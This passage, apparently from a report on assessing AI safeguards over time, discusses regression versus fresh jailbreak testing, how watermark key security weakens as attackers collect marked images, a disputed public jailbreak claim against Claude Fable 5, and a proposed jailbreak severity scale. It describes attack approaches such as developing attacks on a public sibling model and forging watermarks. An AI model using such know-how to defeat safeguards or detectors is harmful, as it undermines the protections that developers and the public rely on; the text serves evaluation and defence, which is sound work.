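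Under the UK institute's principles, developers should plan regular reassessments. These can include both methods OpenAI used for Astra, which were repeating jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods (regression testing) and running new rounds of attacks with its latest automated attackers. Regression tests show whether an old weakness has returned, but they can't find new ones, and they become easier to pass as developers train on the known attacks. A report that contains only regression tests is therefore weak evidence of security.

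OpenAI has been publishing new results often. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update of two related models, has its own sections on multiturn jailbreaks and prompt injection. *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a new section on safeguards, followed on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after the original Astra card. A reviewer who relied on the September figures to judge the model on sale in December would be using results for a different product.

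### When a key changes or an attack appears

Replacing a watermark key changes only some of the results. If the owner draws the new key independently, an adversary has to start collecting marked images again, so any estimate of key security based on the number of images observed applies to the new key with the count reset to zero. The results for compression and crafted inputs should stay about the same if the owner keeps the same decoding network. Anyone who has estimated the old key can continue to forge marks with it for as long as the detector accepts it.

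Changing the watermarking software is also harder, because the detector must keep recognising old images. Gowal and colleagues expect several versions to be in use at once and warn that a weakness may be "inherited" from one to the next. Stopping people from extracting a mark is difficult once the images are in circulation. A report that covers only the newest version is therefore incomplete if the detector still accepts older ones.

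A result can become outdated even if the safeguard hasn't changed. Gowal and colleagues note that publishing one model from a family may make a private model from the same family easier to attack, because attackers can develop attacks on the public model and try them on the private one. A test based on the assumption that attackers had no such substitute would then represent a weaker adversary than the real one.

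If a newly published attack works under the conditions of an earlier evaluation, it disproves any claim that the safeguard can't be defeated under those conditions, and it lowers any estimate of the effort required. The earlier figures remain true of the attacks that produced them. For example, a detector that recognised 99% of compressed images still does so after someone publishes a way to forge the watermark it looks for.

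Reviewers also have to establish what a claimed attack achieved. In June 2026 a researcher publicly claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. According to Kovacs, an editor at the trade publication SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them. It said the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain genuinely dangerous content.

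If another model wrote an answer, as Anthropic objected, that answer is not evidence about Fable 5. If Fable 5 wrote it but the information was harmless, which was Anthropic's other objection, the safeguard may still have failed to refuse something it was supposed to refuse. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the requirement the developer stated beforehand. Anthropic was also judging its own product, so an outside assessment of the examples would have carried more weight.

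There is no common standard for describing how severe a jailbreak is, as Anthropic pointed out in an announcement covered by SecurityBrief UK. The company proposed a five-level scale for cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, based on four measures that include how much capability an attacker gains and how broad the gain is. Such a scale could help reviewers compare reports if developers publish the number of successful attacks at each level. If they published only the severe ones, a safeguard could appear to improve because its developer classified more failures as minor.

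### When the stock of outputs grows

An estimate of a watermark key's security can become outdated just because the owner keeps using the watermark, which lets attackers collect more marked images. If testers have shown that a key withstands a certain attack with a million marked images, the result doesn't cover an adversary with ten million. The reviewer needs to compare the number of images in the test with the number people can collect, and ask how quickly the number they can collect is growing.

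Gowal and colleagues report that Google's watermarking system, SynthID-Image, had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. That is an average of roughly 13 million a day since Google announced the system in August 2023, or a million in under two hours. An adversary could collect only the published ones, and neighbouring frames of a video may reveal little more than a single frame. The marks may also come from several versions of the system. Even so, a test with a few thousand images would be weak evidence of security against an adversary who gathers marked images from the web for a year.

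Random-perturbation results become outdated when ordinary use changes, for instance when a popular website adopts a new image format or people start using a new editing tool. Publishing more images doesn't make them outdated, because it doesn't make compression more damaging. A watermark's owner can watch for changes in ordinary use and test each new edit as it becomes common. It is much harder to track what adversaries have collected, so an owner who reports a security level should also state when the evaluators will repeat the test, either as a date or as a number of published outputs.
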